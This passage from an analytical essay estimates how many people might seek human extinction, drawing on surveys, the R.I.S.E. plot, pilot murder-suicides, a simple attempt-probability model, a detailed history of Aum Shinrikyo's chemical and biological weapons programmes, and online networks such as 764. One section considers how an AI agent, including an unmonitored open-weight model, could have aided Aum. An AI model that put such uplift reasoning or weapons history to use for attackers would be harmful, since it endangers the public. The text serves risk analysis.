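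Careless answers are common enough to cause this problem. Arceneaux and colleagues noticed that the Medium Chaos group tended to pick the middle option on other questions too, and that its members in Britain and the United States were more likely to admit not taking surveys seriously. They mostly left this group out of their interpretation, although it was 15 to 21 percent of the sample.

The researchers kept the High Chaos group, but some of its members may be no more reliable. Agreeing with any of the seven statements raises the score, so anyone who habitually agrees gets a high score. In both Britain and the United States, High Chaos respondents also agreed more than Low Chaos respondents with all six of the survey's policy statements. These included a halt to all immigration and the view that the death penalty is never justified, two positions that seldom appeal to the same voters. Several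 of the differences were small, but habitual agreement would produce this pattern.

To check whether people were agreeing out of habit, Petersen and colleagues added two statements in praise of order, which a chaos-seeker would have to disagree with. The spread of scores hardly changed. They also used attention checks to screen out some careless participants. Habit alone is therefore unlikely to explain the scores. The added statements are a weak test, though, because Bertrams and Krispenz found that answers to them were only weakly related to answers to the other seven.

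Joke answers are harder to detect. Bertrams and Krispenz asked participants at the end whether they had taken part seriously and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Only three people said no, but this question identifies only the jokers who admit it. Petersen and colleagues found that people with a high Need for Chaos were more inclined than others to share hostile rumours to amuse their friends. Someone who spreads false stories for fun may well joke on a questionnaire too.

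Many people who say society should burn are probably just venting. In the Penn State poll, 27 percent of those who distrusted the government wanted to let institutions burn, compared with 14 percent of those who trusted it. Young and Arceneaux found that people with a high Need for Chaos had more trust than others in Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency, which he was then advising on cuts to federal spending. Someone who says society should burn but trusts a cost-cutting office is most likely angry with the government.

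No study appears to have measured omnicidal intent directly. David Althaus, who researches the dangers posed by malevolent people, has said he knew of no estimate of how many omnicidal actors there are. A questionnaire could hardly produce a reliable one, because people who seriously planned to kill everyone would have good reason to hide it, and some bored teenagers might claim the intent without meaning it.

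One survey item combines harm to others with harm to oneself, as true omnicide would. *What is malevolence?*, an online review of research on dark personality traits, reports that over 16 percent of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. Agreement this widespread must include a great deal of ordinary spite, since "some people" could mean only a former boss or someone else the respondent resents.

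### People who tried

At least one group set out to do roughly what the survey statement about a disaster describes. Two college students in Chicago, Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, founded a small group called R.I.S.E. They believed that humanity was ruining the natural world, and planned to kill most people with disease and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen survivors. They later narrowed their target from the whole world to the area around Chicago. Some of their recruits were alarmed and informed the authorities, and police arrested the two founders in January 1972. Nobody died, and the founders later fled to Cuba.

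R.I.S.E. fits the definition of an omnicidal actor because its founders wanted almost everyone dead and took steps toward that. The High Chaos group was 5 percent of American adults, which would be about 13 million people today. If one in 100,000 of them went as far as Schwandner and Pera did, about 130 people in the United States would be making such preparations. Some could be doing so in secret, but secrecy is difficult for a group that needs recruits, as it was for R.I.S.E.

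The other known cases are less clear. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own followers to survive the coming war. Guy Edward Bartkus, the efilist who bombed the Palm Springs clinic, wanted all life gone but attacked one building. Whether either case counts as attempted omnicide depends on whether the term refers to what the attacker hoped for or to what the attack could conceivably have achieved. Hardly any recorded attack qualifies under the second, stricter definition.

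### The rarity of chemical and biological attacks

If many organised groups wanted mass death, more of them would presumably have used chemical or biological weapons by now. After Aum's attack and the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and news organisations, several prominent figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (2018) looked back over roughly 25 years and found no such attack.

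Al-Qaeda made what Leitenberg calls a mildly serious effort to obtain anthrax, but it never acquired a dangerous strain and gave the work to someone unqualified. The Islamic State controlled a large city and had plenty of money, but the chemical agent it made in 2015 was of poor quality. It was still the first group to do anything similar since Aum some 22 years earlier. One private count lists 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017. Leitenberg suspects that the number is inflated, and there were no reported deaths from the chemicals.

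Leitenberg thinks Aum and al-Qaeda both failed to make an anthrax weapon mainly because they had no dangerous strain, and also because their staff lacked the skill. He argues that official American studies of the danger assumed attackers would have a high-quality weapon and did not consider who could make one. This supports the idea that a lack of means, rather than a lack of motive, has been the main obstacle. But motives seem to have been scarce too, at least among organisations. When Leitenberg listed the groups that should cause concern over the following two years, he could name only al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and he thought both might already be too weak.

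Leitenberg considers the anthrax letters, which killed five people, the most important exception. He attributes them to a highly trained scientist at the leading American biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill and materials that terrorist groups lacked. The sender was evidently not trying to wipe out humanity, but the case shows that one person sometimes has both the ability and the intent to do harm.

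None of this gives us a rate for omnicidal attempts. Most of the groups that sought these weapons wanted to win a war or frighten a government, so a count of their attacks includes some that were not meant to kill everyone. The count also leaves out people who wanted everyone dead but never looked for a weapon.

### Killing strangers and oneself

A better way to learn how many people would kill strangers on a large scale is to look at people who already can. Few other jobs come as close to the imaginary doomsday button as an airline pilot's. On any working day, a pilot could kill a large number of strangers and die with them, within minutes and without accomplices, money or special materials.

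A few pilots have deliberately crashed airliners with passengers aboard. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, flew his plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard, including himself. Investigators blamed the captain for the 2013 crash of a Mozambican airliner, in which 33 people died. Other cases are disputed. American investigators attributed the 1999 loss of an EgyptAir flight with 217 people aboard to a co-pilot's actions, but Egypt's government rejected that conclusion.

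As a rough illustration with round numbers, suppose that pilots have deliberately crashed airliners six times in 40 years, and that an average of 200,000 people worked as airline pilots during that time. That would be one such crash for every 1.3 million years of pilots' work, or about one pilot in 44,000 over a 30-year career.

This figure could be too low or too high. Airlines screen pilots for mental illness, so the rate among people in general might be higher. But a suicidal pilot may barely think about the passengers, and killing 150 strangers is much less extreme than killing everyone, including one's own family and friends. I expect only a small fraction of the people who could do the first would want to do the second.

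Many mass shooters expect to die, and some kill strangers for no reason that anyone can establish. The man who killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017 shot himself before police reached him, and FBI analysts could find no single clear motive. Every large population therefore includes people willing to kill strangers and themselves, with or without a doctrine. These cases offer almost no evidence on whether such people would extend the killing to all of humanity.

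### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, a failed extortion plot or curiosity about what would happen.

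Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" includes more than omnicidal people. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if the world economy shrinks by more than half and stays that small for over a decade. Someone who blew up a city to punish its inhabitants could belong to the residual and still want most of humanity to live.

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and that no threat of punishment would stop them. Among 6 billion adults, one in a million is 6,000 people. He offers no data for the figure, so it is a guess. The pilot calculation suggests that the figure isn't absurd for his broad category, but the number of people who want everyone dead could be far smaller.

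People who want mass destruction do little harm on a global scale while they lack the means, so the danger comes from people who are both willing and able. Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Destroying civilisation would still mean destroying hundreds of cities, which no single person could do, but he thinks hundreds of people would each destroy at least one, especially after the first attack had spread the idea. A weapon that could kill billions in one use would need only one willing person or team, so it would be dangerous even if it were much harder to make.

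Reducing the number of willing people may therefore help less than it seems. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. We don't know in advance how destructive a new weapon will be, so we don't know whether civilisation's survival would require fewer than a thousand willing users, fewer than ten, or none. Halving the number makes the difference only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one.

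### From willing people to attempts

A simple formula connects the number of people to the chance of an attempt. Let N be the number of people who are both willing and able, and p the chance that any one of them tries in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, as in Torres's example of 500 people with a doomsday button, so:

chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

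The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 6 billion adults and one in 10 million is willing to release a destructive AI agent, which gives 600 people. If 1 percent of those are able to do it, six people are both willing and able. If each of the six has a 1 percent chance of trying in any year, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 percent a year.

If a new technology made half of the willing people able and changed nothing else, including people's motives, N would rise from 6 to 300, and the chance of at least one attempt in a year would rise to about 95 percent. If one person in a million were willing, which is Bostrom's figure, instead of one in 10 million, and still only 1 percent of them were able, N would be 60 and the yearly chance about 45 percent.

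By the same formula, cutting the number of willing people, N, from 6 to 3 halves the yearly chance of an attempt, from about 6 percent to 3 percent. Cutting N from 300 to 150 only lowers the chance from 95 percent to 78 percent. Efforts to dissuade or treat potential attackers therefore work best while few of them are able to act.

If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a success among 300 able people would be about 3 percent a year, rather than 95 percent. A 3 percent risk would still be intolerable, but the difference shows how much depends on whether the weapon works and whether anyone can stop it.

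Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. A widely reported attack could inspire others, so attempts would come in clusters. Five people who have to work together count as one potential attempt, and any of them might talk to the police. Willingness and ability may also be related. Someone in the grip of despair or delusion may find it hard to finish a long technical project. If so, even if 1 percent of the public were able to carry out an attack, fewer than 1 percent of the willing would be.

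### What the absence of past attempts can bound

The historical record puts some limit on these numbers. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in T years, we can be about 95 percent confident that its yearly rate is below 3/T. If nobody had attempted omnicide in the 80 years after 1945, the rate of attempts would probably be below about 4 percent a year.

The illustrative 6 percent is higher than that. At 6 percent a year, we would expect about five attempts in 80 years, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1 percent. If we count R.I.S.E. as an attempt, the upper limit rises to about 6 percent, so the example is only just compatible with the record. The limit for today should be somewhat higher than these figures suggest, because the world population has grown from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to over 8 billion now, and a smaller population would have had fewer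 potential attackers.

We also know only about attempts that came to light. A person who spent a year on a hopeless plan and gave up would leave no trace, and police may have stopped others without learning how far they meant to go. A successful attempt would leave nobody to record it, so the useful evidence comes from failed ones. Most early attempts would presumably fail, so knowing of so few failures gives us a real reason to think that serious attempts have been rare.

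Eighty years without an attempt is much weaker evidence that few people are willing than that attempts are rare. The record limits only the number of attempts, which depends on how many people are willing, how many of those are able, and how often they try. If each willing and able person has a 1 percent chance of trying each year, an upper limit of 4 percent on the annual chance of an attempt allows about four such people in the world. The record is equally compatible with those four being the only able people among 400 willing people or among 40,000.

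If half of the willing people became able, 400 willing people would mean 200 able ones and an 87 percent chance of an attempt each year, while 40,000 would make an attempt practically certain. Both figures start from the highest rate the record allows, and the true number of willing people could be far lower, though R.I.S.E. shows that it has not always been zero.

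## What did Aum Shinrikyo achieve, and why did it not achieve more?

Two students founded R.I.S.E., and their recruits reported them before they could do any harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of members, its own scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. It worked on weapons of mass destruction on and off for about five years and killed a little over 20 people with them.

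Much of what we know about these programmes comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Japanese police had mostly gathered evidence for the sarin trials and paid less attention to the weapons that failed. From 2008 the team interviewed senior members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Some details are still uncertain. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and the head of the biological programme refused to take part. The second edition, published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012), withdrew an earlier finding that Aum's factory had produced a small amount of nerve gas.

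### From rescue to killing

Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. In 1985 he began calling himself a holy warrior with a mission to save the world. He predicted a catastrophe but taught that people could prevent it if at least 30,000 of them gave up ordinary life and reached enlightenment through spiritual practice.

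Aum never came close to that number. At the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, of whom only 390 had cut ties with their families and handed over everything they owned. In August 1988, according to Danzig and colleagues, the sect shifted its aim from saving everyone to saving its own members, and in 1989 Asahara decided to hasten Armageddon.

The killing started for a more ordinary reason, to keep a death secret. In September 1988 a member drowned during religious training, just as Aum was preparing to seek legal recognition as a religion. Asahara's senior followers secretly burned the body to avoid a scandal. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man, had seen what happened and wanted to leave Aum. In February 1989 five senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders.

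Two months later Asahara preached about *poa*, the idea that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, because death will save the victim from a worse rebirth. Like promortalism, this presents death as good for the person who dies, though it depends on reincarnation. The sermon came after the murder, so Asahara seems to have adapted the doctrine to justify it. In November six followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara assured them that the family would be reborn in a higher world.

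Asahara and 24 followers then ran for parliament in February 1990, in a campaign that cost about $7 million. Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes, and none of the 25 won a seat. Many members who had left the communes to campaign went back to their old lives. Asahara blamed a conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews and concluded that the public was not worth saving.

Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a review of the Danzig team's findings, that the election defeat appears to have turned Aum from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The team's chronology puts the change earlier. Asahara had already told a senior follower to prepare to turn Aum into a military organisation, and had asked his followers to name the most powerful poison before they killed Sakamoto. He had also reasoned that losing the election would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction,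 so the defeat probably removed his last reason to wait.

### Members, money and scientists

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and had attracted tens of thousands of followers in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from $300 million to $1.5 billion, with the highest coming from University of Pittsburgh teaching slides. Members who joined the communes gave up all their property, and new recruits could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood.

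A small inner circle did the weapons work. Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who had left a steel company's research department, ran the scientific projects. Seiichi Endo, a virology student, was in charge of biological weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, made the nerve gas. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, helped Endo and Tsuchiya after little more than a year in medicine. They had good degrees but hardly any experience of running a laboratory or a factory.

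Their ambitions were much broader than their training. They discussed plasma weapons, giant lasers and mirrors in space. Aum bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and members visited an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's ideas about earthquake machines. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records a trip to Congo in October 1992 to look for the Ebola virus. Aum also bought a Russian military helicopter. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports in *Other Violent Incidents* that the group set out to make 1,000 automatic rifles.

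### Biological attacks that harmed nobody

After the election, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, the poison that causes the paralysing illness botulism. Between March and July 1990, Aum carried out 20 to 40 attacks by spraying a liquid that it believed contained the toxin. The targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

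Endo started again in 1992 with anthrax. He obtained a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. Senior colleagues knew this but believed he had made it deadly by "genetic engineering". One of them, Fumihiro Joyu, remembered Endo inviting him to see the proof through a microscope, but Joyu had studied telecommunications and was poorly placed to judge. Scientists later analysed samples of what Aum had released and found that the bacteria were still harmless.

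Aum sprayed this material from a building in a residential part of Tokyo in the summer of 1993, and later from trucks. The sprayer broke down repeatedly and, according to Nakagawa, once spouted like a whale. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police came to ask questions. Several members accidentally breathed in the material but did not become ill.

### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Tsuchiya made faster progress with sarin, a nerve agent first developed in Germany in the 1930s. He produced a small amount in the summer of 1993, within about a month of setting up his equipment. Murai then told him to make about 70 tonnes. Tsuchiya was reluctant, but Aum built a factory that employed about 100 members and cost an estimated $30 million. The factory had leaks and accidents and never produced any sarin, so all the sarin Aum used came from laboratory work.

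In late 1993 Aum twice tried to use sarin to kill the leader of a rival religious organisation. On the second attempt Aum's truck caught fire, and one of the attackers was poisoned so badly that he needed an antidote to survive.

On 27 June 1994, Aum members drove a redesigned truck to Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a dispute involving the group. They released sarin near the judges' housing, but the wind carried it towards other homes. The sarin killed eight people, none of them judges.

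Aum also used VX, another nerve agent, against individuals. Bleek describes Aum's assassination attempts with chemicals other than sarin as consistently unsuccessful, but the Ministry of Justice lists one that killed a man in Osaka in December 1994, after Asahara wrongly decided that he was a spy.

On 1 January 1995 newspapers reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji. Expecting a raid, Aum destroyed its stock of nerve agents. In March it learned that police were about to search its buildings. Tsuchiya had to make a new batch of sarin within two days, using an ingredient that Nakagawa had hidden. The batch was only about half as pure as the sarin used in Matsumoto. On the morning of 20 March five members released it on trains heading for the station next to police headquarters.

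Sources disagree about the number of deaths. Prosecutors in Asahara's trial initially counted 11 deaths in Tokyo, many early accounts give 12, and the Ministry of Justice gives 13. Some recent counts give 14 because another victim died in 2020. The figure of eight for Matsumoto includes a woman who died in 2008 after 14 years of severe brain damage.

The number of injured depends even more on the definition. For Tokyo, the ministry counts more than 5,800 people who received benefits as victims. Danzig and colleagues give 6,252, mostly people who sought compensation, but estimate that only a few hundred had serious physical injuries. For Matsumoto, the ministry gives about 140 injured, based on trial records, while other sources give figures of 200 and more than 500.

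### Why Aum did not kill more people

A lack of hands-on skill was one of the main reasons Aum's biological weapons failed. Scientists call this skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Bleek compares it to riding a bicycle, since reading about cycling doesn't teach anyone to balance. Endo had studied viruses, but his weapons were based on bacteria. Danzig said at the launch of the 2011 report that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A professor at Endo's old university told the team about an experienced colleague who had needed six months at a leading laboratory to master a technique that Endo may have been trying to use.

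Someone without this skill may also be unable to tell what went wrong. Endo blamed the sprayers for the failure of his anthrax, while others suspected the bacteria. Aum could not ask an outside expert, so it never settled the argument. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, similarly describes an amateur in an improvised laboratory whose cultures might fail for weeks for no clear reason.

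Better technique might not have changed the result. Aum appears never to have had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and Bleek thinks that even with one, it would probably have failed at a later stage. The chemical programme is a better test of how much skill matters, because Tsuchiya was trained for the work. He made sarin from published science, which took far less practice than Endo's work. But he was a laboratory researcher, and nobody in Aum knew how to run a chemical plant. Nakagawa blamed the factory's failure mainly on poor project management.

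Aum also rewarded loyalty more than competence. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising, and he kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya knew far more chemistry than the people above him but had little authority. When he objected in April 1994 to an inferior production method that Nakagawa had introduced, Murai reprimanded him severely. An engineer warned Murai that the first sarin truck would catch fire. Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire with Murai inside. Global Security Newswire reports that senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he based decisions on false reports.

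Aum's leaders kept changing projects. Danzig and colleagues compare them to children who get bored with a toy when it proves difficult. While working on sarin, Tsuchiya also had to make LSD, mescaline, other nerve agents and explosives. When the researchers asked Nakagawa why Aum had returned to military work in 1992, he answered that everything depended on Asahara's mood.

Secrecy made these problems worse. A government or company that needed a bacteriologist could advertise for one, but Aum had to choose from people it already trusted. It avoided ordering bacteria from official collections because investigators might trace the purchase. It often built its own equipment, partly to save money and partly because Asahara believed Aum could do everything itself.

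The police disrupted the programmes several times without knowing they existed. In October 1990 they arrested three leaders over an illegal land purchase. Aum assumed a raid would follow and removed all traces of its weapons work from the site. The resulting court cases and a feud with local residents took up much of the leaders' time. If Aum had not destroyed its purer sarin in early 1995, the subway attack would probably have killed more people. Nakagawa thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

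### Why it lasted so long

Six years passed between Taguchi's murder and the subway attack. Aum survived partly because its leaders persisted despite frequent accidents, some of which nearly killed members. They moved from botulinum toxin to anthrax and then to sarin, and replaced the truck that caught fire with a better one.

The inner circle also became harder to leave as it committed more crimes. Asahara always assigned several people to each crime, and one participant later testified that each expected someone else to object if it was wrong. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him locked for a month in a tiny room where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told interviewers that later violence had not troubled him. According to Bleek, about a dozen people carried out the attacks, and many workers at the production sites probably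 did not know what they were making.

Legal status as a religion brought tax benefits and made the authorities reluctant to interfere. Tokyo's government initially refused to recognise Aum because parents had complained that it was taking their children. Members protested and threatened to sue the governor, and officials gave in. Aum became a recognised religion in August 1989, six months after it murdered one of its members.

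Police missed many warnings. The killers left an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home. In Tokyo in 1993, officers collected samples of the foul-smelling material but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. After Matsumoto they focused on a resident with weedkiller in his house, although the judges living nearby were handling a case against Aum. The encyclopedia article *Tokyo subway sarin attack* describes two anonymous letters sent to the media in September 1994, one blaming Aum for Matsumoto and the other warning of what sarin could do in a crowded subway. Traces of sarin found near the compound were not enough for a prosecution, because Japan had no law against making poison gas.

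### What the case shows about other groups

The main lesson of *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) is that biological mass murder is very hard. Aum failed despite having money, dedicated people and strong motivation. Asahara seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Bleek, he decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

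Danzig and colleagues emphasise persistence instead. Aum wasted money, put the wrong people in charge and believed in absurd technologies, but still produced a weapon that killed people. Their report, as quoted in Fox News' *Study*, concludes that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same". Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but a loaded one eventually comes up.

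The comparison works only if attempts differ from one another. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But if Aum's liquid contained no effective toxin in 1990, spraying it 20 times was no more dangerous than spraying it once. Persistence helped with sarin because members could see what had gone wrong and fix some of it, which they mostly could not do with biological weapons.

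Rosenau's conclusion therefore holds for biological weapons and Danzig's for chemical ones, at least for a group like Aum. The prediction that others were "likely" to succeed has less support. Leitenberg's review found no comparable attack since Aum's. Aum was also unusually lucky with the police, and perhaps in recruiting a chemist as capable as Tsuchiya. Aum's sarin killed commuters but came nowhere near threatening humanity, so even this success offers little evidence that a similar group could cause extinction.

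### Was Aum omnicidal?

Aum could be omnicidal even if it expected its own members to survive, since its 10,000 Japanese members were fewer than two in every million people alive in 1995. During the 1990 attacks, Asahara invited followers to a seminar on Ishigaki, a remote southern island, and told them that they would escape a coming disaster and that outsiders were doomed. About 1,000 people came, and many decided to join the communes. Asahara evidently expected large numbers of people in Tokyo to die and wanted his followers away from the city. His demand for 70 tonnes of sarin also suggests that he wanted to do far more than assassinate a few people.

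In *Destroying the World to Save It*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton portrays Asahara as a guru who tried to make his own prophecy of the world's end come true. But the prophecy also had a political side, and in 1994 Aum set up its own ministries, modelled on the Japanese government. Danzig and colleagues think the subway attack was meant to fulfil Asahara's predictions and help Aum take over the state. Aum would then have needed survivors to govern. Several other attacks targeted people who stood in Aum's way, such as judges, lawyers, defectors and suspected spies.

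Aum is best described as an apocalyptic group whose leader at times held an omnicidal belief. He may never have decided whether he wanted to rule the outside world or see it die. Most of his followers knew nothing of the attacks, so it would be wrong to count thousands of Aum members as omnicidal actors. Probably dozens at most knowingly took part in attempted mass murder.

### The software business

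Aum was much more successful with computers. In early 2000 Japanese police revealed that companies linked to the sect had written software for at least 80 firms and ten government agencies. The companies usually worked as subcontractors, so customers did not know who had written their programs. When the Defence Agency found out, it postponed introducing a new computer system. Tokyo's police force had bought a system for tracking 150 of its vehicles, including unmarked cars, and Aum had obtained data on 115 of those vehicles.

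No known attack followed, and writing business software takes different skills from breaking into a protected network. But the contracts show that members could do technical work well enough to satisfy paying customers, even after the arrest of Asahara and most of the inner circle. One likely reason is that programmers can test their work immediately and at little expense. A program that doesn't run usually produces an error message, whereas Endo had no comparable signal of what was wrong with his bacteria. Programming also requires no dangerous materials, and a sect with so many science graduates would have had plenty of people able to learn it.

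### What an AI agent would have changed

A capable AI agent would have helped Aum least with published knowledge, which it already had. Tsuchiya did his early research in a university library. Aum had less access to expert criticism. An agent might have told Asahara that Endo's evidence was worthless, without Aum having to trust an outsider. Asahara might not have listened, though, since Murai ignored an engineer's correct warning about the truck.

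An agent could also have replaced some of the people Aum needed. Planning, purchasing and design took up much of the inner circle's time, and anyone who learned of the plans might have left or gone to the police. If the agent had run on a company's servers, the company's staff might have noticed it, but they would not have noticed an open-weight model on Aum's own computers.

The physical obstacles would have remained. A software agent needs people, or machines it can control, to handle materials and equipment. It can explain a laboratory technique, but the person following its advice still has to learn it. Second Thoughts argues that assessments of AI and biological weapons overlook this kind of skill. Aum would still have had to obtain dangerous bacteria, and wind would still have blown its sarin off course. An attack carried out entirely through computers would avoid these problems and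 produce no smells for neighbours to report.

Releasing the agent would have eased some of Aum's management problems and worsened others. Asahara could not have interrupted a released agent with a new enthusiasm, as he repeatedly interrupted his scientists. But if he had given it a foolish plan, nobody could have corrected it, and it might have kept pursuing the equivalent of Endo's harmless anthrax. Asahara would also have had to let something act without his orders, which he seldom allowed his followers to do.

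## How do such people organise today?

Few people who want mass destruction today belong to an organisation like Aum. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, Zoschak and Keneally (2026) identified 74 attacks and foiled plots with some link to extremism, online radicalisation or grievance. They could connect only 12 of the 92 people involved to a specific group, and six of those 12 supported the Islamic State.

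Some misanthropic killers act alone, and a few belong to small closed groups. Many more people take part in loose online networks, and most of them never try to kill anyone.

| | Lone actor | Small cell or closed community | Loose online network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people join | There is nothing to join, though many read or post in online communities | Through friends and personal trust | Through games and chat apps, often by proving they have committed a crime |
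| What they share | At most, ideas picked up online | A doctrine or grievance, and sometimes a home | Violent images, slang and competition for status |
| Who gives direction | The actor | A leader or a few core members | Nobody overall, though individual chat groups have leaders |
| What skills it has | One person's | Those of a few trusted people | Those of many people, including some hackers, but most are young |
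| How police usually find it | Someone notices a threat or post, or the attack happens | A member or recruit talks, or police investigate a lesser crime | Victims, tips, reports from internet companies and seized devices |

### Lone actors and small cells

A lone actor can keep a plan secret because nobody else needs to know about it. In ABC News' *Top FBI official warns 9/11 is still inspiring terrorists inside America* (2026), the FBI's co-deputy director, Chris Raia, says that the bureau has become better at stopping large plots, but that people radicalised at home are much harder to detect. Raia was discussing supporters of foreign terrorist groups, but the same is true of anyone who plans alone.

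A lone actor is limited to one person's skills, money and time. Some apparent lone actors turn out to have had help. Guy Edward Bartkus bombed the Palm Springs clinic by himself, but US prosecutors alleged that a man he had met in antinatalist forums had sent him chemicals for explosives. The man died in custody before trial.

Members of a small cell usually know one another personally, as those of R.I.S.E. did. The Zizians, a more recent closed community, gathered around a blogger in the San Francisco Bay Area and included several people with a background in computing. Zoschak and Keneally attribute the killing of a landlord in January 2025 to members of the group, an allegation that prosecutors still had to prove. They classify the killing as an act of grievance. Although it doesn't suggest a wish to kill everyone, the case suggests that technically skilled people sometimes join closed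 groups that turn violent.

A cell can also prepare more thoroughly than most people acting alone. Five Islamic State supporters allegedly watched their targets and trained with several kinds of firearm for a planned attack on bars in Michigan and an amusement park in Ohio, but the authorities stopped them before they could carry it out. In general, Zoschak and Keneally found that attackers with an ideology were significantly more sophisticated than nihilistic ones.

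### The Com and 764

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose collection of online groups whose members encourage one another to commit crimes. Vision of Humanity's *The nihilistic violent extremist ecosystem* divides the groups' activity into sexual extortion, cybercrime and offline violence. ISD, the research institute that published Zoschak and Keneally's review, advises internet companies to treat these groups as a changing subculture rather than as organisations with fixed names and members.

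The best-known group in the Com is 764. According to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a study from a terrorism research centre in Nebraska, Bradley Cadenhead, a 15-year-old Texan, founded it in January 2021 and named it after part of his postcode. Its members befriend children on games and social media and persuade them to send intimate images. They then threaten to publish the images unless the children hurt themselves or obey other demands. Members gain status by sharing recordings of the abuse.

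Although 764 has no overall command, its inner groups can be strict. Newcomers often have to show they have taken part in a crime before they can enter the higher-level channels. Senior members oversee recruitment, and leaders keep lists of who is responsible for what. The entry test presumably keeps out some undercover officers and gives members a reason not to talk. But members also earn status through recordings, which are evidence. When the FBI searched one Florida man's home, it found a collection sorted into labelled folders, one named "764".

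Some members of 764 begin as victims. *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (Levine, Thomas and Bruggeman, 2025) describes how a man overseas used the gaming platform Roblox to draw a girl in Connecticut into the network. She feared further extortion and began to take part in similar threats, including bomb threats in her own town. After her arrest, she cooperated with the authorities. Coercion can make someone obey for a while, but a coerced member is a poor choice for a long secret project because she has good reason to talk once she feels safe.

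Police arrested Cadenhead in 2021, and he is serving an 80-year sentence, but 764 survived by splitting into subgroups. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, has studied 295 arrested offenders from 764 and the wider Com in 33 countries. VORTEX, a European research network, puts the number of victims in such cases at almost 5,400 by May 2026.

The Com includes some capable criminals, and hackers associated with it broke into the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023. But most participants are young. Britain's National Crime Agency describes them as predominantly teenage boys, and 82 percent of the 764 members facing US federal charges were under 25 when arrested. ISD's *Hybrid Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* reports that Russian-linked actors have targeted young people in these networks to get them to carry out violence abroad.

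### Networks that celebrate killing

No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764, comes closest to an omnicidal aim. Baumgartner describes its goal as societal collapse and total annihilation, with no plan for a new society. Its members' actions are much more limited. ISD's *Terror without ideology* found that they try to copy one another's attacks, most often stabbings of elderly people. In 2025, Wisconsin police arrested a 12-year-old over a series of arsons that the child believed would earn membership.

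The Maniac Murder Cult began in eastern Europe and combines neo-Nazi ideas with praise for random killing. One of its leaders, a Georgian national, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2025 to soliciting hate crimes. He had tried to persuade a recruit to carry out attacks in New York, but the recruit was an undercover FBI employee, a risk for any group that recruits strangers online and can't easily tell who they are.

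In 2025 more of the American violence came from the True Crime Community than from 764. The True Crime Community is an online fandom whose most extreme members idolise and copy school shooters. Zoschak and Keneally counted 16 attacks and plots from nihilistic subcultures that year, 12 of them by people from this fandom. Five of the 12 were attacks, which killed six people, and the other seven were plots that the authorities stopped. Zoschak and Keneally link only three attackers or suspects to 764, and before May 2025 they had found no American member of 764 involved in any attack or foiled plot.

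These imitators want other fans to remember them, so they too need an audience that survives.

### Efilist and promortalist forums

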